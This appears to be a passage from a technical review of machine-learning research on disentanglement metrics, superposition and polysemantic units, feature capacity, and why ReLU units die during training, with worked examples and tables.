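A dimension's score is 1 if it contributes to only one factor and 0 if it contributes equally to all of them. The overall score weights each dimension by its total contribution, so an inactive dimension does not affect it. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor's shares across the dimensions.

The two approaches can disagree. The table assumes predictors that recover whatever the dimensions contain and give equal credit to equally useful ones.

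| What the dimensions carry | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: f₁, B: f₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A: f₁, B: f₂, C: inactive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A: f₁, B: f₂, C: f₁ again | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| A: f₁ − f₂, B: f₁ + f₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: 2f₁ + f₂, B: inactive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A: f₁ − f₂, B: inactive | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| A: f₁, B: inactive | 0.5 | 1 | 1 (f₁ only) |

In the fifth row, A takes a different value for each combination of the factors, so it carries both of them completely, and no other dimension carries either. MIG is therefore perfect even though A mixes the two factors. *FAVAE* (2019) reports a similar result on simple data, where a large β gathered all the factors into one latent and produced a high MIG.

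This weakness matters for dead units. Suppose B dies in the rotated pair. A is as mixed as before and the layer has lost information, yet MIG rises from 0 to 0.5. A stable MIG, like the one researchers found in an experiment with a VAE and a sparse autoencoder, is therefore weak evidence that the surviving units stayed clean. DCI disentanglement detects the mixing but not the loss of a factor, so its score in the last row is perfect even though the second factor is missing. *Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus* (2022) corrects for this by multiplying the score by the rank of the table of contributions divided by the number of factors, which would reduce the score here to 0.5.

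MIG values from different studies are not always comparable. Chen and colleagues calculated MIG from the noisy values of the latents, while *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses their means. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) gives both versions and reports that the noise lowers the score. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) divides the gap by the total information that all dimensions carry about the factor, instead of by the factor's entropy. If one dimension carries 0.1 bits about a 1-bit factor and the others carry nothing, the usual formula gives 0.1 for that factor and the 2021 formula gives 1.

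### Learning disentangled dimensions without labels

MIG and DCI require the true factors, which are usually unknown. Locatello and colleagues proved that a method can't, in general, learn disentangled dimensions from the data alone. Their theorem applies to two or more statistically independent factors that have a probability density. Infinitely many reversible transformations of these factors make every new variable depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution exactly the same.

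The simplest case is two independent factors with standard normal distributions. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and standard normal. If a model generates images from the original pair, another model can generate exactly the same images from the rotated pair by first undoing the rotation. The images alone don't determine which pair is the true one, so any representation learned only from them will be entangled with respect to at least one pair. The theorem extends this to distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones, by using other transformations.

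Disentanglement can still succeed in practice, but the theorem implies that something besides the data distribution must favour the right axes, such as the model's design or some structure in how the data arose. The separate noise on each latent of a β-VAE may be one such influence.

To test how well these influences work, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts for each combination. On average, the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The random start accounted for the rest, and often led a model with poor settings to score higher than one with good settings.

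They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Settings chosen for their score on one dataset did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7 percent of the time when reused with a new random start on the same dataset and score. This fell to 59.3 percent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 percent when the score was also different. MIG and DCI disentanglement largely agreed on which models were better, so the choice between them is unlikely to explain the results.

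Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentanglement helps a model learn from few examples. They trained classifiers to recover the factors from the latents and divided the classifiers' accuracy with 100 training examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have better ratios, even with classifiers built from decision trees, which should benefit most from clean dimensions. The researchers advise caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled and they tested only one kind of task.

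### Class-selective units and accuracy

Research on image classifiers approaches the question of benefit through single units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours one class of image:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A unit with an average output of 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers then ablated units and found that removing selective ones was no more harmful than removing others. The correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The negative correlation was mostly due to the early layers.

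Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation can make a replaceable unit look unimportant, and that it can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. They therefore added average selectivity to the training objective so they could encourage or discourage it directly.

Discouraging selectivity raised one network's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, another set of small photographs, from 51.57 to 53.60 percent as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. On CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. Discouraging it in individual units also made even the most selective combinations of units less selective, so the networks had not merely moved the selectivity to directions between the units.

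These findings are about selectivity for classes, and Morcos and colleagues note that they did not test selectivity for features. A clean edge detector that responds equally to edges in cats and cars has a class selectivity of zero. Leavitt and Morcos mention a 2018 study by Ukita, which found that ablating units selective for edge orientation did more damage than ablating less selective ones. A network can therefore do without class-selective units and still rely on clean feature detectors.

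Class selectivity is also awkward to use in research on dead units. A dead unit scores 0, so a layer's average falls when units die, even if the other units don't change. Leavitt and Morcos found that stronger pressure for selectivity came with more dead units in one of their networks, although they ruled out those units as the reason for the lower accuracy. Dead units and selective units increased together, but the same pressure may have caused both.

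*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning during the first epochs (passes through the training data), so a unit that is dispensable at the end of training may have been useful earlier.

### Robustness to noise

Most of these tests measured accuracy on ordinary images. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that monosemantic features help more when conditions are poor. They pretrained an image network without labels and compared its ordinary features with two cleaner versions, one from an SAE and one from non-negative contrastive learning (NCL), which prevents features from taking negative values during pretraining. They then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and trained a simple classifier on each set of features. The table gives the percentage accuracy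 on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | SAE | NCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| 60% | 54.9 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| 90% | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |

With correct labels, the cleaner features had no advantage, and on another dataset NCL lost 1.8 points. With 90 percent of the labels wrong, the cleaner features gained 11 to 14 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that well-separated features make a classifier less likely to fit the noise. In a related test, fine-tuning the whole network in a way that kept features monosemantic raised accuracy by 3.9 points when only 10 percent of the training samples were available. This gives some support to the old hope that clean dimensions help a network learn from few examples.

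It is less certain that clean meanings caused the gains. Zhang and colleagues measured monosemanticity as the share of a dimension's activating images that belong to its most common class. The ordinary features scored 1 percent, the lowest possible with 100 equally common classes, while the SAE scored 7.2 percent and NCL 12.3 percent. Even NCL was therefore far from one class per dimension. Both methods also make features sparse, and sparsity alone might protect a classifier from noise.

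The evidence on unusual images is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues found gains of 0.7 to 2.2 points on sketches, stylised pictures and corrupted photographs. But in a follow-up to their work on selectivity, Leavitt and Morcos found that reducing class selectivity protected networks against natural disturbances, while increasing it protected them against adversarial attacks (changes designed to cause errors).

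### Fractured and entangled representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that an accurate network can still have a poor representation. They call a representation fractured if it handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which handles each concept once and keeps it separate from the others.

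Kumar and colleagues' main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small network draws each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position, so a unit's response to every possible input can be shown as an image. Kumar and colleagues took a network that had evolved to draw a skull, converted it into an equivalent layered network, and trained a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull by gradient descent.

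The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their internal units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after layers of irregular patterns. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, while changing single weights in the trained network distorts the whole skull.

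A rotation could make a good representation look disorderly, as it does for units A and B. Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely because the disorder remained when they viewed the activity along other axes and when they changed the weights in random directions. A shortage of units can't explain the disorder either, since the trained network had the same architecture as the evolved one. If Kumar and colleagues are right, gradient descent can produce mixed units even when the same architecture allows a cleaner solution.

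The evidence that this harms large models is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests separate mechanisms for counting different things, but they didn't look for those mechanisms inside the model. Picbreeder is also an unusual source of networks, because people chose its pictures over many generations, which favours networks that change in ways people find meaningful.

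*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) tested the role of Picbreeder's methods by replacing its human users with AI models that can interpret images. A network from this process that generates an image of a skull was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but its weights did not neatly control features such as the mouth or eyes.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent and changed the objective. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the first network's activations, and rewarded the first network for activations that were easy to rebuild. On a picture of a butterfly, this gave more regular and symmetrical units. They also tried it on division modulo 97, a task on which a network can fit its training examples long before it solves new ones. The best version reached 99 percent accuracy on new problems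 in about one-twelfth as many training steps as a network with only weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Changing the representation clearly helped, but the reward was for regular activations, not for having one factor per unit.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks to draw Picbreeder images, then made the units clearer by removing some of them. They found pairs of units in the same layer with very similar activity, deleted one of each pair at random, retrained the network and repeated the process. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units showed clearer shapes and more consistent symmetry. To measure the effect, they changed one weight at a time and counted how often an AI model still recognised the picture. Their method scored above zero on all three images, while three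 standard pruning methods scored zero at the same network size. The score also depended on depth, peaking at a particular number of layers for each image.

Losing units therefore does not always make the remaining units more mixed. Do and colleagues deleted only units that had a near-duplicate, so the network did not have to fit more features into the others. Units that die during training may have no near-duplicate.

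## What theory says a shortage of units does

When a unit with no near-duplicate dies, the network may lose the feature that unit carried or fit it into the units that still work. Only the second outcome makes those units more mixed. Researchers have worked out which outcome gives the lower loss in networks small enough to analyse completely, with features they chose themselves.

### A network that compresses features

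The best-known example is the toy model that Elhage and colleagues built to study superposition. Its input is a list of n features, each of which is either zero or a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into a point h in m dimensions by multiplying each feature's direction, wᵢ, by its value and adding up the contributions, as in the standard account of features as directions. It then estimates each feature from h, using the same direction, a bias and a ReLU:

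estimate of fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The dot product wᵢ·h multiplies the matching coordinates of the two vectors and adds the results. The sum consists of the signal, |wᵢ|²fᵢ, and an interference term, (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ, for every other feature j. A feature whose vector is at right angles to wᵢ causes no interference, and one whose vector points in the opposite direction causes negative interference. The loss is the squared error of the estimates, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

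The ReLU makes overlapping directions worthwhile. When only feature j is on, the estimates of all the other features should be zero, and the ReLU makes them zero wherever the interference is negative. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, though it weakens the signal. Without the ReLU, the model never represents more features than it has dimensions.

With the ReLU, the model's response to a shortage depends on how often the features are on. In the earlier example, the model always had two dimensions for five features. When the features were often on, it kept two and left out three. When each feature was zero on 80 percent of inputs, it stored the four most important ones as two opposite pairs and left out the fifth. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

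### Sharing out capacity

Feature capacity measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, while one that the network leaves out has a capacity of 0. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions.

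Suppose a layer has three units, each representing one feature, and one unit dies. The table shows three ways to arrange the three features in the remaining two dimensions.

| Response | Feature directions | Capacities | Clean units |
|---|---|---|---|
| drop the third feature | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 2 of 2 |
| put the second and third in opposite directions | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 of 2 |
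| spread all three at 120 degrees | (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2) | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0 of 2 |

In the second row, the paired features each have a dot product of 1 with themselves, −1 with each other and 0 with the first feature, so each has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 1 + 0) = 1/2. In the third row, every pair of directions has a dot product of −1/2, so each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The total is 2 in all three rows, so the limit on capacity doesn't determine how the network will divide it among the features.

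Capacities also stay the same if we rotate the axes, so a rotation could mix both units in the first two rows without changing them. In the third row, no rotation can produce a clean unit, because its axis would have to be at right angles to two of the three directions. In a plane, that is possible only if those two directions lie along the same line.

The arrangements also fail on different inputs. With the features at 120 degrees and no bias, the ReLU readout is exact when one feature is on. When two are on at strength 1, it estimates each at 1/2. When all three are equally strong, they cancel and the model can't distinguish them from an empty input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red and a medium salmon map to the same point of the plane. If colours can contain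 at most two of the three features, each colour has its own point.

A proof for larger layers shows that a ReLU readout can usually identify which on/off features are present if the feature directions are nearly evenly spread and few features are on at once. With d units and n features, the limit is roughly d / log n active features, ignoring a constant factor. Losing units therefore reduces how many features can be active at once and still be identified, even if the layer still stores all of them.

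In trained toy models, features tend to form small groups. When Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs at many levels of sparsity, with half a dimension per feature. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two groups in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of 2/3 and each in the pair has 1/2, for a total of 3. Features in different groups do not interfere, so extra crowding in one group need not affect the other. The paper proves that toy models settle into groups of this kind if they use all their capacity.

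### When sharing beats dropping

Two on/off features in one dimension are the simplest case for comparing dropping with sharing. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other.

If the network drops one feature, its best estimate of that feature is the mean, p, and the mean squared error is the feature's variance, p(1 − p). If the features share the dimension, as in the earlier example of superposition, the layer holds h = f₁ − f₂, and the network recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When both features are on, which happens with probability p², h is 0 and so are both outputs, so the total error is 2p².

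Sharing is better when 2p² is less than p(1 − p), which means p must be below 1/3.

| p | Error from dropping one | Error from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.005 |

Shi and colleagues work through the same example but guess 0 for the dropped feature. This raises the error of dropping it to p and moves the crossover to 1/2. They point out that guessing the average would give a lower error.

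They also show that the best linear readout of the shared dimension leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. The total error is p(1 − p), the same as for dropping one feature, so sharing can reduce the error in this example only if the readout is nonlinear.

The crossover depends on the features' relative importance. If errors in the second feature count v times as much as errors in the first, with v below 1, dropping the second gives a loss of v·p(1 − p) and sharing gives a loss of (1 + v)p². Sharing is better when p is below v / (1 + 2v). At p = 0.05, the network should therefore drop the second feature if it is less than about one-eighteenth as important as the first.

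Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension and found sharp boundaries between three outcomes, in which the dimension represents only the first feature, only the second, or both. In a comment on their work, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version without biases and found another way for the features to share the dimension. When both are frequent and important, each can have a weight of about 1/√2, so the dimension carries their sum.

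These calculations assume independent features. If two features are never on together, storing them in opposite directions causes no errors. Elhage and colleagues found that their models tended to put such features in opposite directions and to keep features that occur together at right angles. When two features that occur together had room for only one dimension, the model stored their sum and lost the difference between them. So if a dead unit's feature moves to another unit, the best choice is probably a unit whose feature rarely occurs with it.

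### The marginal-loss rule

Scherlis and colleagues extended this comparison to any number of features that share a fixed total capacity. A feature's marginal value is how much the loss would fall if the feature had slightly more capacity. At the lowest loss, all features with capacities between 0 and 1 have the same marginal value, λ, because otherwise moving capacity from a feature with a lower marginal value to one with a higher marginal value would reduce the loss further. A feature has a capacity of 0 if its marginal value there is at most λ, and a capacity of 1 if its marginal value there is at least λ.

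Features share dimensions when each increase in a feature's capacity is worth less than the one before, because it is then better to spread capacity over several features. If each increase is worth more than the last, it is better to give some features a whole dimension and others no capacity.

Exact thresholds are known for a network that uses squaring units instead of ReLUs to compute a weighted sum of squared features. Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, which for a feature with an average of zero is E[f⁴] / E[f²]². A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a feature that is usually zero but occasionally large has a higher one. When the kurtosis is 3 or less, the optimal network represents the most important features, one per dimension, and drops the rest. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions.

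If each feature is zero except on a fraction p of inputs, where it takes a random value between −a and a, its kurtosis is 9 / (5p). This is above 3 when p is below 0.6, and is 36 at p = 0.05. The formulas for this model then give the best arrangement for a layer with three features and only two dimensions. Two features have an importance of 1, and the importance of the third varies.

| Importance of the third feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each other feature |
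|---|---|---|
| below 0.057 | 0 | 1 |
| exactly 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| above 1.89 | 1 | 1/2 |

These are the same three sets of capacities as in the earlier table. If a unit dies in this model, the features' importance therefore determines whether each remaining dimension holds one feature or a mixture. If the features are on more than 60 percent of the time, the network would always keep the two most important and drop the third.

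The thresholds depend on the activation function and the task. When Scherlis and colleagues trained the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues with six features in three dimensions, features still shared dimensions when one was orders of magnitude more important than the others. The extent of the mixing also differs: opposite pairs can leave a unit with just two features, while in the squaring network the features that share dimensions are spread over many units, however we rotate the axes. Being one unit short could therefore affect one other unit heavily or many units slightly.

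### Clean and mixed ReLU units

The hidden dimensions in the basic toy model have no activation function, so the model can rotate them freely. To study individual units, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to each hidden dimension. For each setting, they trained 1,000 models with ten features of decreasing importance and five units, then examined the one with the lowest loss.

| Share of inputs on which each feature is on | What the five units carry |
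|---|---|
| 50% or more | five features, one per unit |
| 20–50% | three features on clean units, three more on two mixed units |
| 15% | two features on clean units, five more on three mixed units |
| 12% | one feature on a clean unit, six more on four mixed units |
| 5–8% | eight features, all on mixed units |
| 4% or less | all ten features, each on its own pair of units |

All these models have half as many units as features, but the number of clean units ranges from zero to five. The models with only clean units drop the most features. Since the table shows the best of 1,000 models, an ordinary training run may end up with a different arrangement.

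A second network had to compute the absolute value of each feature. If units aren't shared between features, this takes two units per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. With 100 features and 40 units, all the units were clean when each feature was active in at least 30 percent of inputs. At 10 percent a few were slightly mixed, and at 0.1 percent all were highly mixed. Between those last two levels, units for the most important features tended to stay clean, while many others responded strongly to one feature and weakly to others. These mixed units would look clean to someone who checked only their top-activating inputs, as would the invented HTML unit that fires weakly on chess openings.

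### The quadrant classifier

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) describes two small networks with weights set by hand. Their task is to identify which quadrant contains a point (x, y), where both coordinates lie between −3 and 3. The first network has four clean units in its first layer, which compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(−y) and ReLU(y). The second has three mixed units, which compute ReLU(x + y), ReLU(−x + y) and ReLU(−x − y).

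In the clean network, each quadrant has a unit in the next layer that adds the outputs of the two matching detectors and subtracts 1.25 times the outputs of the other two. For the point (2, 1), the upper-right unit gets 2 + 1 = 3. The lower-right unit gets 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, and the other two get negative totals, which the ReLU turns into zero. The network correctly classifies the point as upper right.

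In the mixed network, the three units represent the upper-right, upper-left and lower-left quadrants, one each. The score for the lower-right quadrant is 2 minus the total output of the three units, so it is highest when their outputs are close to zero.

| Point | Mixed units' outputs | Lower-right score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3, 0, 0 | 0 | upper right, correct |
| (−2, 1) | 0, 3, 1 | 0 | upper left, correct |
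| (2, −2) | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | lower right, correct |
| (2, −0.5) | 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | upper right, wrong |

The clean network classified all 1,000 test points correctly, while the mixed one scored 86.6 percent. Every error involved the lower-right quadrant, where the mixed network classifies a point correctly only if x + y is between −1 and 1.

Bleher writes that the narrower layer "forces" its three units to encode mixtures, and the word is common in this field. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) say that in the classic explanation of mixed units, having more features than units forces the network to put unrelated features on the same unit. Ivanitskiy and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the pigeonhole principle, by which not every feature can have its own unit if there are more features than units.

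But three clean units are enough for the quadrant task. Keep a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x) and c = ReLU(−y), and remove the detector for y > 0. Then score the quadrants as follows, where ε is a small positive bias:

upper right: a − b − c + ε

upper left: b − a − c + ε

lower left: b − a + c − ε

lower right: a − b + c − ε

When y is positive, c is zero and the bias ε makes the output an upper quadrant, while for y below −ε, c outweighs the bias and the output is a lower quadrant. Errors occur only in the thin strip where y is between −ε and 0. With ε = 0.06, this strip covers 1 percent of the square, so the accuracy is about 99 percent. The second layer of Bleher's three-unit network can compute these scores, so the design needs no extra units. Using the same method for x would leave only two clean units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−y), with errors in two thin strips.

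This works because y is almost always either positive or negative, so the absence of one feature implies the other. The remaining y-unit still responds only to y < 0, but the next layer also uses its inactivity as a sign that y > 0. This wouldn't work with the independent features in the toy models, because the absence of one gives no information about another.

Bleher also trained networks of both sizes from random weights. The network with four first-layer units reached 99.7 percent accuracy, and the one with three reached 99.9 percent. Two units in each network depended mainly on one coordinate, while the remaining two in the larger network and one in the smaller mixed both. So training did not produce a fully clean solution in the larger network, even though it had enough units for one, and the smaller network had no larger share of mixed units. This is one small task, and calling these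 units mixed depends on treating the signs of x and y as the features. Bleher points out that rotating the input axes by 45 degrees would swap the clean and mixed labels of the two handmade networks.

### When a lost unit must mix the others

The pigeonhole argument is valid if the network keeps every feature and each feature changes the output of at least one unit. With more features than units, some unit must then respond to at least two features, but the other units may still respond to only one each. For example, if a layer has 100 units with one feature each and one unit dies, one of the remaining units could take on the lost feature while the other 98 stay clean.

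A shortage of units guarantees even one mixed unit only if several conditions hold. The layer must have no spare units, because an unused or duplicate unit could take over the lost feature and remain clean. The feature must be valuable enough to keep, which by the marginal-loss rule depends on its importance and how often it is active. The network must also be unable to infer the feature from others, whereas the quadrant classifier can infer y > 0 from its other features.

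The network must also relearn the feature after the unit dies. If training has ended, the unit's death only removes its contribution, and the other units in its layer respond exactly as before. If training continues, the network may still not reach the arrangement with the lowest loss for its new size, which is the one capacity theory describes. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent has trouble moving between geometric arrangements, so it often ends at one that isn't the best.

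If any of these conditions fails, the other units can stay clean. In some cases the network loses nothing, because a spare unit takes over or the feature was redundant. In others it drops a feature and becomes less accurate. Counting clean units can't tell these cases apart, so an experiment also needs to measure which features the network still represents.

### Mixed units without a shortage

Mixed units can also arise when a network has more than enough units to give each feature its own. Rotated axes are one cause. Lecomte and colleagues describe another, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Random starting weights can happen to favour the same unit for two features, and training can then strengthen the overlap.

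They studied this in a version of the toy model with at least as many hidden units as features. Only one feature is on at a time, and the loss includes a penalty on the sum of the hidden units' absolute outputs. At the start, each feature has small random weights to many units. Training the model to reconstruct the feature raises each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty lowers all of them at the same rate, so the largest weight tends to grow while the others shrink toward zero.

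For example, suppose a feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 to two units and the penalty reduces each weight by 0.01 per step. To keep the length of the feature's weight vector constant, the rebuilding term must raise each weight by 1.4 percent, which is 0.0112 for the first and 0.0084 for the second. The first weight grows by a net 0.0012 and the second shrinks by 0.0016. As this continues, the second weight falls to zero and only the first unit represents the feature.

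Two features may share a unit. If their weights have the same sign, each feature activates the estimate of the other, and training separates them to reduce the resulting error. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU in the readout removes the interference. Since the features are never on together, this overlap then adds no error for training to reduce.

By a rough count, if 100 features land at random on 200 units, about 25 of the 4,950 pairs of features should share a unit, since each pair has a 1 in 200 chance. About half of these pairs have opposite signs, so about 12 should remain even though there are twice as many units as features. With 200 features and 400 units, about 25 should remain, so the share of features affected stays the same. This is consistent with a summary in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), which says that a constant fraction of features collide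 even when units outnumber features.

According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models. The mechanism probably depends heavily on how often features occur together. If two features that share a unit are sometimes active at once, they cause errors, and training might then separate them.

Noise during training may also cause units to mix features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) discusses a proposal about dropout, a training method that switches off units at random. A network can protect a feature from dropout by storing copies of it on several units, and those units may then carry more than one feature. In this case, switching off units does encourage mixing, but the units are lost only temporarily, and the mixing comes from the need for backup copies.

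Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, showed how much the course of training can matter when the number of units is fixed. They compressed 512 rare features into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 ReLU units to recover them. They counted a unit as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its total response when they presented the features one at a time.

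Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each weight change, reached the same loss but had very different numbers of clean units. All of them had twice as many units as features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one clean unit, five had two, and the other four had nearly clean units. At low rates, many units responded to a large fraction of the features.

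The clean units had moderately negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried starting all the biases at about −1. At first no unit fired on any input, so the whole layer was dead by the usual definition and the gradient was zero. They then added a small amount of weight decay on the biases, which moves a bias towards zero whether or not the unit is active, and the units eventually began to fire and learn. The resulting networks had mostly clean units at every learning rate tested, and their loss was slightly lower. Even the cleanest networks kept about 64 highly mixed units, which mainly adjusted the network's confidence in its estimates.

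## Why units die and how they are counted

In theoretical work, researchers choose how many units a network has, but in ordinary training a network can end up short of units by accident, when some that worked at the start stop working. Training can kill a ReLU unit by pushing its input sum, z, below zero on every input, and this happens much more easily when the layer's inputs lie far from zero.

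### How a working unit dies

A single large update can kill a unit. Many networks are trained with Adam, which changes each weight by at most about the learning rate in one step. Norton reasons that if all the changes push the same way, a unit's input sum moves by about the learning rate times the number of inputs. With a learning rate of 0.00025 and inputs of about 1, one step can move the sum by 0.78 for a unit with 3,136 inputs, but by only 0.016 for a unit with 64. In Norton's agents for the Atari game Breakout, a layer with 3,136 inputs per unit typically lost 75 percent of its units, and the next layer, with 64 inputs per unit, lost 27 percent. These losses fit the reasoning, but Norton points out that a different explanation also predicts that the first of these layers would lose more.

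The position of the inputs matters too. Norton measures it with the offset:

offset = distance from zero to the average input / √(sum of the inputs' variances)

Suppose a layer has two independent inputs with averages of 3 and 4, each with a variance of 0.5. The average input is √(3² + 4²) = 5 from zero and the spread is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the offset is 5/1 = 5. If a new unit has weights of −0.6 and −0.8 and no bias, its input sum averages −5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The unit is dead from the start, because the sum would have to be about seven standard deviations above its average to turn it on.

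A unit with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 is initially active for every input. The table shows what happens if each training step lowers both weights by 0.1, assuming normally distributed inputs.

| Steps | Weights | Average input sum | Standard deviation | Inputs that turn the unit on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 5 | 0.71 | practically all |
| 6 | 0, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.14 | practically all |
| 7 | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 84% |
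| 8 | −0.2, 0 | −0.6 | 0.14 | practically none |

The unit goes from always on to dead in two steps because the inputs are close together, so the boundary moves past almost all of them at once. If we first subtract the averages from the inputs, the weighted sum of the inputs averages zero whatever the weights are. The unit then stays on for half of the inputs at every step, and only a change in the bias can kill it.

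With random starting weights, the offset also roughly equals the distance between a typical unit's average input sum and zero, in standard deviations of that sum. Simon, Adams and Zou used the same quantity to predict how many latents of a sparse autoencoder start out dead. Norton found an offset of 0.904 for the activations of GPT-2 small and a median offset of 27.54 for Pong screens passed through layers with random weights.

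### Subtracting the average screen

Pong screens have such a large offset because most of the screen is a bright background that never changes. Norton trained agents on Pong twice with the same six sets of frozen early layers, once on ordinary screens and once after subtracting the average screen from every screen. The subtraction lowered the offset from 23–33 to about 0.7, and the number of live units in the first trained layer rose from 3–6 to 59–63 out of 64.

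The subtraction also made learning much faster. On ordinary screens, no agent with frozen early layers reached a training score of 18 (the maximum is 21) in 50 million steps. With the subtraction, all of them reached it within 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with trainable early layers.

Subtracting the average changes the early layers' input, so Norton also tried leaving the screens unchanged and adding a fixed vector to those layers' output. Agents ended with 56 to 63 live units when the vector lowered the offset and 2 or 3 when it raised the offset. Both methods also change the overall size of the inputs, so the offset may not be the only cause.

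Norton could not say how many units in these agents were dead before training began. But random starting weights should leave about half of the units on, so many of the Pong units probably died during training. In Norton's sparse autoencoders at four and eight times the usual offset, most of the latents that ended up dead had been alive at the start, and most were dead by step 50.

Keeping more units alive did not always improve performance. In Breakout, the subtraction left 30 to 37 units alive, at least 11 more than the same early layers had without it, but average scores did not clearly improve. Norton also divided the first trained layer's learning rate by 49, which kept 36 to 46 units alive instead of 9 to 26. Those agents scored lower, though a small learning rate can itself slow learning. In a set of image classifiers, raising the offset cut the typical number of live units from 58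 to 19 out of 64, while accuracy rose from 92.8 to 96.4 percent.

Norton had previously concluded that the number of live units measured a game's complexity, but withdrew the claim because the same game could leave either 3 or 63 units alive.

### Death when the task keeps changing

Units also die in networks whose early layers can learn, especially if the task keeps changing. Researchers study this as part of loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning new things. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting because the network may still do well on old tasks.

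*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) introduces Continual ImageNet, a test in which a network learns to tell two kinds of photograph apart, then two others, and so on. Networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they were at best slightly more accurate than a network with no hidden layers. In a second test, the number of units active on less than 1 percent of inputs rose rapidly as a network learned 100 classes, five at a time. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that up to 25 percent of units died over 800 tasks of recognising digits with rearranged pixels.

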